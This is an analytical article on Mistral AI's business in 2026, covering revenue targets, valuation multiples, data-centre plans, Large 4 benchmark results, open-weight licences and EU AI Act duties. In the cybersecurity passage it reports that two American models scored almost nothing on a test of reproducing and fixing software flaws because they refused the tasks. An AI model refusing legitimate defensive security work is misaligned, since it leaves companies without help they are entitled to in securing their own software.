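Mistral's executives have given three versions of a one-billion target for 2026. At Davos on 22 January, Mensch said that Mistral should top €1 billion (about $1.2 billion) in revenue this year, according to *French AI firm Mistral predicts revenue of €1 billion in 2026* (2026), a report from Le Monde and AFP. In February the target was more than $1 billion by the end of 2026, which The Decoder reports as ARR. Chief financial officer Johan Bergqvist told Reuters in September that Mistral was on track for $1 billion of ARR by year-end.

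The January and September targets are far apart. Revenue of $1.2 billion a year averages $100 million a month. Mistral sold about $33 million in January, so if sales rose evenly, they would have to reach $167 million in December. That would be $2 billion of ARR, twice Bergqvist's figure. ARR of $1 billion requires December sales of only $83 million, and with the same even rise, the year's revenue would be about $700 million.

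When Mensch spoke of revenue in January, he probably meant ARR. Maddyness quotes him as expecting to exceed one billion in revenue "by the end of the year", which could mean either ARR or full-year revenue. In April he told Forbes that Mistral was on track to make about $80 million a month by December, or $960 million of ARR, which is close to the later target. If he meant full-year revenue, Mistral is on course for little more than half of what he predicted.

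To reach even the lower target, monthly sales would have to rise by about $4.5 million each month, compared with $2.6 million in the illustration for 2025. But percentage growth would be much lower than in 2025, with ARR rising 2.5-fold rather than twentyfold.

Bergqvist's statement is the latest known guidance, but it doesn't include a figure for September sales or specify whether Microsoft's payments count. The ARR target has stayed at $1 billion since February, although Mistral has since gained Microsoft as a customer that will spend billions. Perhaps most of Microsoft's money will arrive after December, once the data centres are ready. If not, sales to other customers may have grown more slowly than Mistral planned.

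### Revenue multiples

A revenue multiple is a company's valuation divided by its yearly revenue or ARR. Investors use it for companies that have no profits to compare. At the time of JPMorgan's note, Mistral's last valuation of $13.8 billion was about 34 times its $400 million of ARR and 69 times its actual 2025 revenue of $200 million.

The first four rows below use Sacra's figures from early 2026. The others pair later valuations with the nearest published revenue figures, including $47 billion for Anthropic (Nolan) and nearly $600 million for the Swedish company Lovable (Dina, 2026, *‘It’s still day zero’*).

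| Company | Date | Valuation | ARR or annualised revenue | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Early 2026 | $13.8 billion | $400 million | about 34 |
| Cohere | Early 2026 | $7 billion | $240 million | 29 |
| Anthropic | February 2026 | $380 billion | $14 billion | 27 |
| OpenAI | Early 2026 | $500 billion | $20 billion | 25 |
| Mistral | September 2026 | $24.3 billion | $1 billion (year-end aim) | 24 |
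| Lovable | August 2026 | $13.3 billion | nearly $600 million | about 22 |
| Anthropic | August 2026 | $965 billion | $47 billion | 21 |

ElevenLabs, at its autumn valuation of $22 billion, would need about $900 million of ARR to have the same multiple as Mistral in September.

These multiples depend on the dates of the valuation and the revenue. OpenAI's would be 43 at its March 2026 valuation of $852 billion and the same revenue, though revenue had probably grown by then. Mistral's multiple of 34 divides a September 2025 valuation by January 2026 sales. ASML and the other 2025 buyers paid a higher multiple, about 50 if sales followed the even path in the illustration. By May 2026, Mistral's ARR had probably risen well above $400 million, so the valuation was a smaller multiple of current sales than JPMorgan's figures give.

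The September 2026 multiple has the opposite problem, because it uses the revenue Mistral expects to have at the end of the year. If sales were rising evenly towards the target, ARR was about $780 million in August and investors paid about 31 times that. The multiples for Anthropic and Lovable use revenue the companies already had, or nearly had.

Mistral's multiple is higher than Anthropic's even though Anthropic is growing faster. Anthropic's annualised revenue more than tripled between February and August 2026, from a far larger base, while Mistral was aiming for a 2.5-fold increase over eleven months. Lovable's revenue was also tripling, according to Dina. Bergqvist called Mistral the fastest-growing company in Europe, which may have been true of 2025 but looks doubtful for 2026. Investors may have paid more because they expect the Microsoft agreement to add revenue not yet included in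 ARR, or because there are few other European model developers to invest in. Some investors, such as the EU-backed Scaleup Europe Fund, also have political reasons.

### The growth and profit a multiple requires

A high multiple can be reasonable if revenue grows enough and the company eventually keeps a good share of it as profit. Suppose the September 2026 investors want a return of 15% a year for five years. Mistral's value would have to rise from $24.3 billion to about $49 billion. Suppose also that by then it is a mature company worth 25 times its yearly profit after tax, and that it issues no new shares. The revenue it needs depends on its profit margin, the share of revenue left after all costs and taxes:

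| Profit margin in 2031 | Revenue needed | Growth per year from $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $19.6 billion | 81% |
| 20% | $9.8 billion | 58% |
| 30% | $6.5 billion | 45% |

With a 20% margin, Mistral would need sales nearly ten times its 2026 target, or about 2% of the $430 billion market that JPMorgan estimates. Growth of 58% a year is much slower than Mistral's so far, but that rate becomes harder to sustain as a company gets larger. The assumption about new shares is also generous. Mistral sold a stake of about 14% in September, and it will probably need more money for data centres. After each new share sale, the business would have to be worth more in total for earlier investors to get the same return.

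Revolut is a profitable company valued at a similar multiple of revenue. It had revenue of $6 billion and a pre-tax profit of $2.3 billion in 2025, according to FW.MEDIA's *20 CEOs* (2026). Its $115 billion valuation is 19 times revenue and 50 times pre-tax profit. If Mistral had $1 billion of revenue and Revolut's 38% pre-tax margin, its September valuation would be about 63 times pre-tax profit. That margin would be difficult for Mistral to reach because it earns part of its revenue by sending engineers to customers and renting out Nvidia chips.

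## Whether Mistral can compete with larger laboratories

JPMorgan listed competition from larger US companies as a risk, but still thought Mistral well placed in Europe. As Benzinga relayed it, the bank's case seems to rest on three premises:

1. European customers want an alternative to foreign suppliers.
2. Mistral can offer them the whole range, from models and coding tools to engineers and computing power.
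3. This range makes up for the much larger resources of its American rivals.

The first premise is true of many governments, defence firms and banks, but less certain for ordinary companies. The second is mostly true, although Mistral's computing business had served outside customers for only two months when the note appeared. The third depends on the task, because Mistral's best model is good enough for many routine tasks but far behind the leading American models on long, difficult ones.

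### What Mistral sells

Besides its large general models, Mistral makes specialist ones, such as Voxtral for speech. In spring 2026, its coding tool, Vibe, gained agents that work remotely on a developer's behalf. Mistral also offers connectors, which link a model to a company's own data and can require a person to approve an action before the model takes it.

Mistral Compute rents out Nvidia chips, either on their own or with Mistral's models and software. According to its published timeline, Mistral approved the idea in April 2025, received its first racks of chips that July and took on its first outside customers in March 2026. Koyeb, the cloud platform Mistral bought, runs applications for developers so they don't have to manage servers. Mistral needed this kind of software to turn its chips into a service that ordinary companies can use.

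Mistral has a wider range than most AI start-ups, but Google's is at least as wide. Google develops leading models and coding tools, designs its own AI chips and runs one of the world's largest clouds. But it does not share the weights of its best models, and it has to obey American law. Mistral's range is therefore an advantage mainly with customers who care about those two things.

Car makers' engineers test designs with a solver, a program that calculates airflow or crash damage from the equations of physics. A single run can take hours. Mistral bought Emmi AI, whose technology replaces parts of this process with a surrogate model, according to W.Media's *Mistral announces AI data center expansion plans, forays into industrial AI engineering*. A surrogate learns from earlier solver runs and predicts the next result directly, which is much faster.

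The project might go like this:

- Mistral's engineers visit the car maker and pick out the simulations that are slow enough to be worth replacing.
- They train a surrogate on the company's old solver results, using either its own machines or Mistral Compute.
- They use Forge, Mistral's customisation product, to adapt a general model to the company's manuals and design rules.
- The general model proposes changes to a design, sends each one to the surrogate and ranks the results.
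- The solver checks the best few designs, because a surrogate can be badly wrong about a shape unlike any it has seen.

BMW is working with Mistral on simulation for vehicle design, and Airbus and ASML also have engineering projects with the company. A supplier doing this work learns the customer's data and methods, which a competitor would have to learn from scratch even if its model were slightly better.

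Most customers don't buy the whole range, however. They run Mistral's models in their own data centres and cloud environments, according to Mistral's *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* (2026). In the same announcement, Mistral opened its platform to other developers' open models, starting with GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, so customers can now run another company's model on Mistral's computers.

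### Data centres, built and planned

The industry measures data centres by the electrical power they can use. Mistral's plans would take it from tens of megawatts to a gigawatt, which is 1,000 megawatts, in about four years:

| Project | Capacity | Target date | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bruyères-le-Châtel, near Paris | 44 MW, with 13,800 Nvidia GB300 chips | Mid-2026 | $830 million loan |
| Sweden | Not given | Not given | €1.2 billion investment |
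| All European sites | 200 MW | End of 2027 | About $10 billion at Mensch's rate |
| All European sites | Up to 1 GW | 2030 | About $50 billion at Mensch's rate |

The Next Web's *Five of Europe's biggest companies just bought compute Mistral has not built* cites Mensch's rough estimate that a gigawatt of computing costs $50 billion. At that rate, Mistral's own gigawatt would cost about twice what investors thought the company was worth in September 2026. Mistral is also working with the Emirati fund MGX, Bpifrance and Nvidia on a 1.4-gigawatt campus in France, which IO+ reports they want to build before 2030. It is unclear whether any of that campus counts towards Mistral's gigawatt.

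Mistral announced the $830 million loan on 30 March 2026. Vucense (2026), a small technology site, names seven lenders: BNP Paribas, Crédit Agricole, HSBC, MUFG, Natixis, La Banque Postale and Bpifrance. If the list is complete, JPMorgan earned nothing as a lender on the deal.

To pay for the rest, Mistral has begun selling computing power that it has not yet built. ASML, Amadeus, Capgemini, Caisse des Dépôts and CMA CGM signed up in August 2026 for what Mistral calls European Compute Units. The contracts last around five years with no early exit, and Mistral can show them to lenders. O'Brien and O'Reilly-Durand, in *La Machine #88*, think this could solve an old problem for European AI companies, whose lenders want to see customers before they finance a data centre and whose customers want to see the data centre before they sign.

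The Next Web points out that Mistral has published no capacity, price or delivery date for any of these units, so outsiders cannot tell how much the five customers have committed. Two of them are not fully independent, since ASML owns part of Mistral and Caisse des Dépôts belongs to the French state.

American companies are spending far more than Mistral. Alphabet's capital expenditure was $44.9 billion in the second quarter of 2026, or about $490 million a day, as O'Brien and O'Reilly-Durand report. Mistral's loan would have covered less than two days of that. Meta spent $31.1 billion in the same quarter. European Business Magazine's *Mistral Raises $830M for Nvidia-Powered AI Centres* compares Mistral's 44 megawatts with plans for 5 gigawatts at Meta and 10 at OpenAI. Mistral's target for 2030 is a tenth of the capacity OpenAI was already planning.

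These comparisons exaggerate the difference somewhat. Alphabet's spending also supports its search engine, YouTube and cloud customers, and Mistral doesn't need computing capacity for as many consumers as OpenAI has. The spending is also risky. Alphabet's free cash flow, the cash left after investment, was negative that quarter, and Meta's was only $784 million. O'Brien and O'Reilly-Durand doubt that a lead in models lasts long enough to justify the spending, since techniques spread and staff change employers. If they are right, Mistral could follow a few months behind at a fraction of the cost.

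But Mistral has to divide a small supply of chips between training models, serving customers and renting capacity to others, including Microsoft. It trained its latest large model on 3,800 processors, far fewer than the 13,800 in the data centre near Paris. The chips it rents out bring in money now but can't be used to train the next model. FrenchWeb's *MISTRAL veut peser dans l’industrie de l'IA* similarly says that the company as a whole must make its research, infrastructure and applications support each other without taking on the full burdens of all three.

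### How good Mistral Large 4 is

Mistral opened a preview of Large 4 on 6 October 2026. The model is a "mixture of experts", meaning it has many specialised parts and uses only a few of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). About 49 billion of its trillion parameters are active at a time, so it is faster and cheaper to run than an ordinary model of the same size. But the computer must still hold all trillion parameters in memory, which takes a terabyte at one byte per parameter.

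Mistral planned compressed versions of its best model that run on four to eight Nvidia B200 or B300 processors, according to Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique*. Eight processors fit in one server, so a bank or ministry could run the model in its own building.

Mensch said Mistral had used 2% of the resources some competitors use for training, according to Journal du Net's *Arthur Mensch affirme que Mistral va rattraper les géants américains de l'IA*. Mistral trained Large 4 partly by trial and error. The model attempted tasks such as writing code, a second model analysed the results, and Mistral used them to improve Large 4. *Mistral launches open-source Mistral Large 4, details AI roadmap* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Mistral ran tens of thousands of these attempts in parallel, producing 33 billion tokens a day.

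Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, called Large 4 the most intelligent model from outside the United States and China. That is a real achievement on so little computing power, but there isn't much competition for the title. Several Chinese open models scored higher. Journal du Net's *Code, finance, français, cybersécurité... On a testé Mistral Large 4* compares it with five of its rivals:

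| Model | Country | General index | Software development | Work in a terminal | Finance | Law | Price per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | US | 52.7 | 74.1% | 59.6% | 53.5% | 5.4% | $50 |
| GLM-5.3 | China | 44.8 | 69% | 38.9% | 55.8% | 8.3% | $4.40 |
| Kimi K3 | China | 43.6 | 69% | 17.2% | 53.1% | 12.9% | – |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | China | 39.5 | 74.2% | 19.7% | 53.5% | 6.7% | – |
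| Mistral Large 4 (preview) | France | 38.4 | 61.7% | 22.7% | 54.7% | 15.8% | $4.18 |
| GPT-6 Luna | US | 38.1 | 66% | 13.6% | 49% | 2.9% | $0.50 |

The general index is version 4.3.2 of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines results from many tests. Large 4 is well behind GPT-6 Astra overall and last of the six models at software development. It leads in law, although every model fails most of the legal tasks, and is roughly level with the others in finance.

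GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI's cheap model, is an awkward competitor for Mistral because it has almost the same general score and its output costs about an eighth as much. The best Chinese models are a problem too. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro has about as many parameters as Large 4, scored 46 on the index and cost $0.13 per test task, compared with $1.13 for Large 4 at full price, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*.

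Artificial Analysis has since made its index harder, and Large 4 scores 26.0 on version 5.0. Raschka (2026) breaks the score down into 40.6 for knowledge work, 31.7 for general questions, 18.9 for coding and 13.0 for science. The index mostly uses English text, and tests of other languages and of vision count separately, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. That puts Mistral at some disadvantage, since Large 4's strengths include French and finding objects in images.

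Mistral advertises its cybersecurity results more than any others. On a test in which models must reproduce a software flaw and then repair it, Large 4 scored 82%, the highest of any model. GPT-6 Astra scored 0% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 1% because they refused the tasks. Both American models scored higher than Large 4 on the other two tests in the cyber index, where refusals mattered less. On the full index, Large 4 ties with GLM-5.3-Flash, a Chinese model about a third of its size.

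A refusal is still a failure for a company trying to fix its own software. Guillaume Lample told Journal du Net that some customers cannot get full access to closed models and so cannot use them to defend themselves. Large 4 may be the better model for those customers despite being less capable in general, but they could also download a Chinese model.

### How far behind it is

On 4 December 2026 the French politician Marine Le Pen said that Mistral was six to eight months behind the American giants. The technology site Frandroid checked the claim against its own ranking and arrived at 8 to 10.5 months, according to HeadTopics' *Mistral AI : Le retard sur l'IA américaine confirmé*. The calculation has three steps:

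1. Take Large 4's score, which is 85.0 on Frandroid's scale.
2. Find the first closed American model to reach that score. Claude Opus 4.6 did so on 5 February 2026.
3. Count the time between the two releases. From 5 February to the preview of Large 4 on 6 October is eight months.

The longer figure is based on GPT-5.2, which had almost reached 84 points in December 2025. Other measures range from 6 to 11 months. Mensch says "a few months".

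Frandroid also found 13 open models ahead of Large 4, 11 of them Chinese. The Chinese developer Moonshot had passed 85 points with Kimi K3 in mid-July, a little under three months before Mistral reached the same level.

The estimate of Mistral's lag in months is imprecise. Frandroid bases its ranking on results from Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis, and HeadTopics' *Classement IA* gives a range of 101.5 to 105.4 points for the leading model, Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If Large 4's score is equally uncertain, it could be off by about two points in either direction. Frandroid projects that the American leaders will gain about 1.3 points a month, so a two-point error would change the lag by about a month and a half.

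The choice of tests matters even more. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, used 17 benchmarks and found open models 4 to 6 months behind closed ones on public tests, but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. Developers can train for a public test, deliberately or by accident, because the questions are on the internet. Epoch AI, a research group, finds that the best open models have been four months behind on average since January 2026. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, the blogger yaroslavvb uses Artificial Analysis's index to put the recent gap at 2 to 3.5 months. Except on the private tests, the best open models have been closer to the frontier than Mistral has.

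A lag measured at release also understates what a customer gives up later. When Large 4 came out, it was eight months behind Claude Opus 4.6, but in December a company could buy a model that scored 18.8 points higher than Large 4. Mistral gained 20 points in the eleven months between Large 3 and Large 4. At that pace, it would need about ten more months to reach today's best American score.

American laboratories broke the record for closed models nine times in 2026, while Mistral released one large model. Its next, Large 5, is apparently already in training, but the American models will have improved by the time it is released. Frandroid estimates that Large 5 would need about 100 points in March 2027, or 104 in June, to be only six months behind. That would take a gain of 15 to 19 points in five to eight months, which is faster than Mistral has managed so far.

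### When a weaker model is good enough

A lag doesn't matter if the older model can already do the job. Suppose a German bank wants to summarise a million loan files, each 20,000 tokens long, in 500 tokens each. At the prices Journal du Net lists, the work would cost about $29,000 with Large 4 and $225,000 with GPT-6 Astra. If both write accurate summaries, the bank gains nothing from Astra's extra ability. GPT-6 Luna would cost only about $2,250, though, so the bank would choose Mistral to keep the files on its own machines rather than to save money.

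O'Brien and O'Reilly-Durand argue more generally that a model needs access to a company's data, tools and permissions before it can do useful work, and that a company may give this access to a slightly weaker model it controls rather than to a stronger one it doesn't. They also expect companies to use several models, reserving the most expensive for the hardest planning. In an interview with The Economist, described in Zonebourse's *Mistral AI menacée de disparaître ?*, Mensch similarly argues that AI covers too many kinds of work for one developer to be best at all of them. He compares it to electricity, which is much the same everywhere but still comes from many producers.

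The comparison with electricity works for loan summaries but not for jobs that only the best models can do. The clearest example is agents that work alone for hours, because their mistakes add up. A model that gets each step right 99.5% of the time finishes a 50-step task without a mistake 78% of the time, while one that gets each step right 98% of the time does so only 36% of the time. Real agents notice and correct some of their mistakes, so the true difference is smaller, but a model that looks almost as good on single questions can still be much worse at long tasks.

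Mistral's Large 4 is about level with GPT-6 Astra on questions for financial analysts, but it completes 22.7% of the terminal tasks, compared with Astra's 59.6%. Even the highest published score for Large 4 on that test, which Mistral reported itself, is 28.3%.

Price matters less in this kind of work. A million output tokens cost $50 with Astra and about $4 with Large 4. If a job of that size replaces a day of an engineer's time, saving about $46 isn't worth a much higher chance of failure.

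Nathan Lambert, who covers open models in his newsletter Interconnects, says that he and many others still pay for the most intelligent model. Open models make a task much cheaper once they can do it, but by then the best closed models can do more valuable ones. In *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), he expects open models to gain ground in repetitive automation. That would suit Mistral, whose customers include many banks, insurers and public bodies with large amounts of repetitive work, but it would suit Z.ai and Xiaomi just as well.

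### What customers have chosen

By October 2026, the Berlin search engine Ecosia was leaving Mistral, though it had looked like an ideal customer. It had dropped OpenAI for Mistral in May, the same month as JPMorgan's note. Xataka's *Un motor de búsqueda alemán ha rechazado a Mistral* reports that Ecosia's founder, Christian Kroll, told Politico that Mistral's models were a year behind the competition and that its servers had been overloaded. He also objected to France's nuclear power and to Mistral's foreign investors.

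Ecosia moved to Melious, a German service that runs open models on European infrastructure, including the Chinese models Qwen, GLM and Kimi, rather than back to an American supplier. Kroll said the move had roughly halved Ecosia's costs and improved quality, according to Punto Informatico's *Ecosia abbandona Mistral, delusa dalla qualità dei modelli AI*. He was comparing Melious with Mistral's earlier models, since Large 4 came out on the day of the interview. Lample offered him early access to the new model. Kroll later told EU-Startups that he cared more about open models in general than about Chinese ones.

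Ecosia's departure is a problem for JPMorgan's argument because Ecosia wanted an alternative to American AI, as the first premise assumes, and found one other than Mistral. The overloaded servers also count against the second premise, since a company that sells both models and computing should be able to meet a search engine's demand. But Ecosia is unlike most of Mistral's customers. It serves huge numbers of people for free, needs the lowest possible cost per answer, and apparently had little custom work tying it to one supplier.

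The contracts Mistral has won suggest otherwise. Its five anchor customers committed to years of computing power in August, two months before Large 4 appeared, when Mistral's models were further behind. They must have wanted something other than the best model. France's budget minister, David Amiel, has said that the government will hire only "sovereign" AI suppliers such as Mistral, which excludes OpenAI. That guarantees Mistral some business however its models rank, though O'Brien and O'Reilly-Durand warn that public contracts can make a supplier complacent.

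Across the whole market, customers have mostly chosen the strongest models. Anthropic's annualised revenue in August 2026 was 47 times what Mistral hopes to reach by the end of the year, though this is partly because Anthropic is older and sells far more widely in the United States. Being behind has not stopped Mistral from growing. It grew twentyfold in 2025 with weaker models than it has now. Customers like Ecosia, which left within five months, may be harder to keep than those who have signed for five years.

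## Earning money from open-weight models under European rules

JPMorgan's note also listed the uncertain economics of open-weight models and European regulation as risks to Mistral. Open weights are the bigger problem. Anyone can copy a model that Mistral paid to train. The company therefore has to earn money from hosting, services and, since October 2026, a licence that stops other companies from freely selling access to its best model. That model probably falls into the strictest class under the EU's AI Act, but complying should cost Mistral much less than competing with cheap Chinese models.

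### Why free weights push prices down

Training a model is expensive, but copying it costs almost nothing. Mistral trained Large 4 for roughly two months on about 4,000 Nvidia chips, according to *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026). At an assumed rent of $3 per chip per hour, the chips would cost around $17 million, excluding salaries, data and failed experiments.

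Suppose a developer spends $50 million in all on a model and releases it under a licence that lets anyone sell access to it. Two companies then host it, and each pays $1 in computing costs for every million tokens. Customers buy 50 trillion tokens in the year before a better model replaces it. (All these numbers are invented.)

| | Host A, which trained the model | Host B, which downloaded it |
|---|---|---|
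| Training cost | $50 million | nothing |
| Running cost per million tokens | $1 | $1 |
| Break-even price if it serves every customer | $2 | $1 |

Host B can charge $1.10 and make a profit. If Host A keeps its price at $2, it loses its customers. If it matches $1.10 and keeps half of them, it earns $2.5 million above its running costs, a twentieth of what it spent on training. With more hosts, the price moves closer to $1.

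Real prices don't fall quite that far, because chips are scarce and some customers will pay more for a reliable host or one they already use. But other companies do host Mistral's models. The Decoder reported that Mistral Large 3 came out in December 2025 under Apache 2.0, a licence that allows almost any commercial use, and was soon available through Amazon, Microsoft, IBM and Together AI as well as Mistral. OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to many models, listed it at $0.50 per million input tokens and $1.50 per million output tokens in *Mistral Large 3 2512* (2025).

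Mistral has also been Host B, since it sells access on its own platform to GLM-5.2, which Z.ai paid to train.

### How Mistral's licences have changed

Mistral has gone back and forth on licences. In May 2024 it released Codestral, a coding model, under terms that excluded commercial use. Mistral said it was happy for partners to build "high-margin products" with its models, but that those products sometimes did nothing to fund its own research.

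Mistral then announced the release of Large 3 and the rest of that model family under Apache 2.0, and it released the smaller Small 4 under the same licence in March 2026. But Mistral's *Modified MIT License* (2025) is a version of the permissive MIT licence that gives no rights to companies with more than $20 million in monthly revenue, unless Mistral grants them a commercial licence. Szczepanski reported that Medium 3.5 also has a modified MIT licence.

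The weights of Large 4 followed on 29 October 2026 under a new "Mistral Ecosystem Open-Weight License", which lets users run, change, retrain and pass on the model, including for profit. *Mistral Large 4* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that the licence makes an exception for "Model as a Service" businesses, which let outsiders reach the model through an API or a hosted endpoint and give them meaningful control over the inputs, parameters or training data. These companies and their affiliates need a separate licence from Mistral for any commercial use.

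The three licences treat customers very differently:

| | Apache 2.0 (Large 3) | Modified MIT (2025) | Large 4 licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large bank uses the model internally | Free | Needs a commercial licence | Free |
| A small start-up builds the model into its software | Free | Free | Free if customers can't use the model directly |
| A large cloud company sells API access | Free | Needs a commercial licence | Needs a commercial licence |

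The Large 4 licence is stricter than Apache 2.0, but it gives large banks more freedom than the 2025 terms do. A bank with €1 billion in monthly revenue can use Large 4 to summarise its loan files without paying Mistral. However, if one of its subsidiaries sells access to Large 4 to other banks, the whole group may need a licence, even for internal commercial work.

Whether a start-up needs a licence depends on its product. A program with a fixed button that makes Large 4 check contracts for missing clauses doesn't need one. A general chat window where customers can type anything might. Cornelißen notes that the licence does not define how much control over the inputs is "meaningful", and advises anyone building such a product to ask Mistral. A start-up that only forwards requests to a model someone else runs is also exempt.

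The restrictions mostly affect cloud companies, including European ones. Melious, the German service Ecosia moved to, could not offer Large 4 without Mistral's permission, whereas the freely licensed Chinese models require no negotiation. Moonshot also restricts its licence for Kimi K3, but according to Cornelißen, it requires a separate agreement only once a group's revenue passes $20 million. Mistral has no revenue threshold, so its terms apply to even the smallest host.

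The restriction matters because few organisations can run Large 4 themselves. Assuming the eight Nvidia chips it needs rent for $4 an hour each, a server costs about $280,000 a year. At Mistral's API prices, the German bank's million loan summaries would cost about $15,000. The bank would have to summarise nearly 19 million files a year before its own server became cheaper. Most customers who care mainly about cost will therefore want a hosted model, and Mistral now decides who may host Large 4.

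### Cheap Chinese models

The licence stops competitors from selling Large 4 below Mistral's price, but they can sell other open models. Mistral's price cut suggests that this competition is strong. During the October preview, Large 4 cost $1.36 per million input tokens and $4.18 per million output tokens. When the weights came out three weeks later, Mistral charged $0.70 and $2.10, about half as much. Greater efficiency may explain some of the cut, but Mistral would have had little reason to pass all the savings on to customers if its model had no close substitutes.

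A price per token can mislead, because some models use far more tokens than others on the same job. Cornelißen gives the average cost of a task in Artificial Analysis's test:

| Model | Score on the Intelligence Index, version 5 | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 32 | $0.60 |
| GLM-5.3 | 32 | $5.01 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 26 | $2.06 |

Large 4 costs less than half as much per task as GLM-5.3, so Mistral can compete with some Chinese developers on price. But DeepSeek's model scores higher and costs less than a third as much as Large 4, which leaves Mistral with little to offer customers who care only about score and cost. Large 4 seems more competitive in coding. Mistral reports that further training raised its score on a test of terminal tasks from 28% to 41%, just ahead of GLM-5.3 at 40%. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which became available for download in early November,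 soon overtook it with a score of 67%.

Low prices have not given open models most of the market. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (2025), by Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue, combines prices and usage on OpenRouter with benchmark scores. Open models reached about 90% of the performance of closed models, which cost about six times as much, yet customers chose closed models for about 80% of their usage. At that price difference, open models' 20% of usage amounts to about 4% of spending.

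These figures are from 2025, and OpenRouter's users are mostly developers, who can switch models more easily than a bank can. The figures also leave out models that companies run on their own machines, as many of Mistral's customers do. Including those would raise open models' share of usage but not what the models' makers earn from selling tokens. Today the price difference can be much larger than sixfold. Mistral has to sell about 24 output tokens from Large 4 to earn as much as OpenAI does from one GPT-6 Astra output token.

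In October 2026 closed models still dominated the market but faced growing competition from open ones, mostly Chinese, according to The Straits Times' *France’s Mistral unveils ‘Le Chonk’, its latest model in sovereign AI push*. Western companies can adopt the Chinese models without dealing with a Chinese supplier, as Ecosia did. Many of these models come under Apache 2.0 or the standard MIT licence, according to a September 2026 comparison of open-weight licences by IntuitionLabs, a technology vendor.

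### Selling what surrounds the model

Mistral's answer is that customers pay for deployment and support, not for the weights. Its sales so far bear this out, since its enterprise customers pay even though they could download most of its models at no charge. Mistral also quotes the American contractor Booz Allen, which praised its help with customisation and with keeping data in a chosen country, as well as the model itself. (A supplier picks the testimonials it publishes, of course.)

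Mistral could keep more models closed and charge for them. It already gives selected partners, such as Orange Cyberdefense, a specialised version of Large 4, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. Competitors can't host a closed model, but customers lose the control that is Mistral's main advantage over OpenAI. That control can depend as much on the contract as on the weights. Mistral's *Partner-served deployment terms* allow it to give six months' notice and then discontinue a product that customers use on a partner's cloud. This is much better than losing a model overnight, but a bank with a freely licensed copy would face no deadline.

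Hosting brings in steady revenue as customers use the model more. But Mistral must buy or rent the chips first, and it competes with cloud companies that buy far more of them. It can recover its training costs through hosting only if customers will pay more than the model costs to run, and the halving of Large 4's price suggests that many won't.

Custom training is harder to copy because the result depends on the customer's own data. Mistral used the same training environment for Large 4 that it offers through Forge, so customers help pay for tools it needs anyway. eWeek's *Mistral 3 Launches for Open AI Era* reported that Mistral also sold custom training alongside the free Mistral 3 models. However, each project uses chips and specialists. Accenture or the customer's own staff can also adapt an open model, and the Large 4 licence does not prevent a bank from doing so itself.

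A bank may have a model's weights and still not know how to connect the model to a thirty-year-old loan system, check its summaries for errors or persuade staff to use it. Forward-deployed engineers help with these problems, and in the months they spend doing so they also learn what else the bank might buy. The American data company Palantir made the role well known, and its engineers turned solutions for single customers into features the company could sell to others.

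Selling engineers' time is harder to scale than selling software. Suppose an engineer costs Mistral €200,000 a year and brings in €300,000. The gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of the work, is a third. Accenture's is about the same, while established software companies often keep 70–80%. To add €100 million of revenue this way, Mistral would need to hire more than 330 engineers and find enough work for all of them.

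This affects the price investors pay for Mistral. Mistral would need $9.8 billion of revenue to give September's investors a 15% yearly return. If engineers' fees supplied 40% of that, it would need more than 11,000 engineers at the same rate. The $9.8 billion figure also assumes a 20% profit margin, which would be hard to reach with so much revenue from work that leaves only a third of its fees before research, sales and administration.

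The engineers make the most financial sense as a way to win long contracts for hosting and models. A customer that pays €300,000 for an engineer and then €3 million a year for hosting is valuable even if Mistral barely breaks even on the engineer. But a customer can take the engineer's help, run the free model on its own servers and buy little else. Mistral has not published how its revenue divides among models, hosting and services, so investors can't tell which kind of customer is more common.

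### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has separate rules for developers of general-purpose models. They must:

- write technical documentation and give it to the authorities on request;
- give companies that build on the model the information they need to understand its abilities and limits;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content used for training.

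The Act exempts models under a free and open-source licence from the two documentation duties. To qualify, the developer must publish the model's weights and information on its architecture and use, and the licence must let people use, change and distribute the model. The copyright policy and the training summary remain compulsory.

Models with "systemic risk" don't get this exemption. Their developers must also test them for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications). The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission within two weeks, but may argue that the model doesn't pose systemic risk.

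The duties began on 2 August 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, and models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Large 4 came out in October 2026, so the duties already apply to it. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mistral's 2025 revenue was about $200 million, and 3% of that is about $6 million, so its maximum fine would be €15 million.

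### How the rules apply to Large 4

Large 4 probably does not count as free and open-source under the Act. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines exclude licences that require a separate commercial agreement for particular uses, and Mistral requires one from companies that host the model. Large 3 does qualify, because it uses the Apache 2.0 licence. The clause that protects Mistral's hosting income therefore probably disqualifies Large 4 from an exemption, but the exemption is not very valuable because business customers expect documentation anyway.

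Mistral's documents do not state whether Large 4 has systemic risk, news.at reports. The published training details allow a rough estimate:

1. Mistral used 3,800 Grace Blackwell chips. Each can perform about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision commonly used for training.
2. Two months is about 5.2 million seconds, so the chips could have performed at most 4.9 × 10²⁵ operations.
3. Large training runs often achieve 30–40% of the maximum, which would give 1.5–2 × 10²⁵.

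Large 4 would stay below the threshold only if Mistral achieved less than about 20% efficiency. That is possible, because models made of many specialised parts and training by trial and error are both harder to run efficiently.

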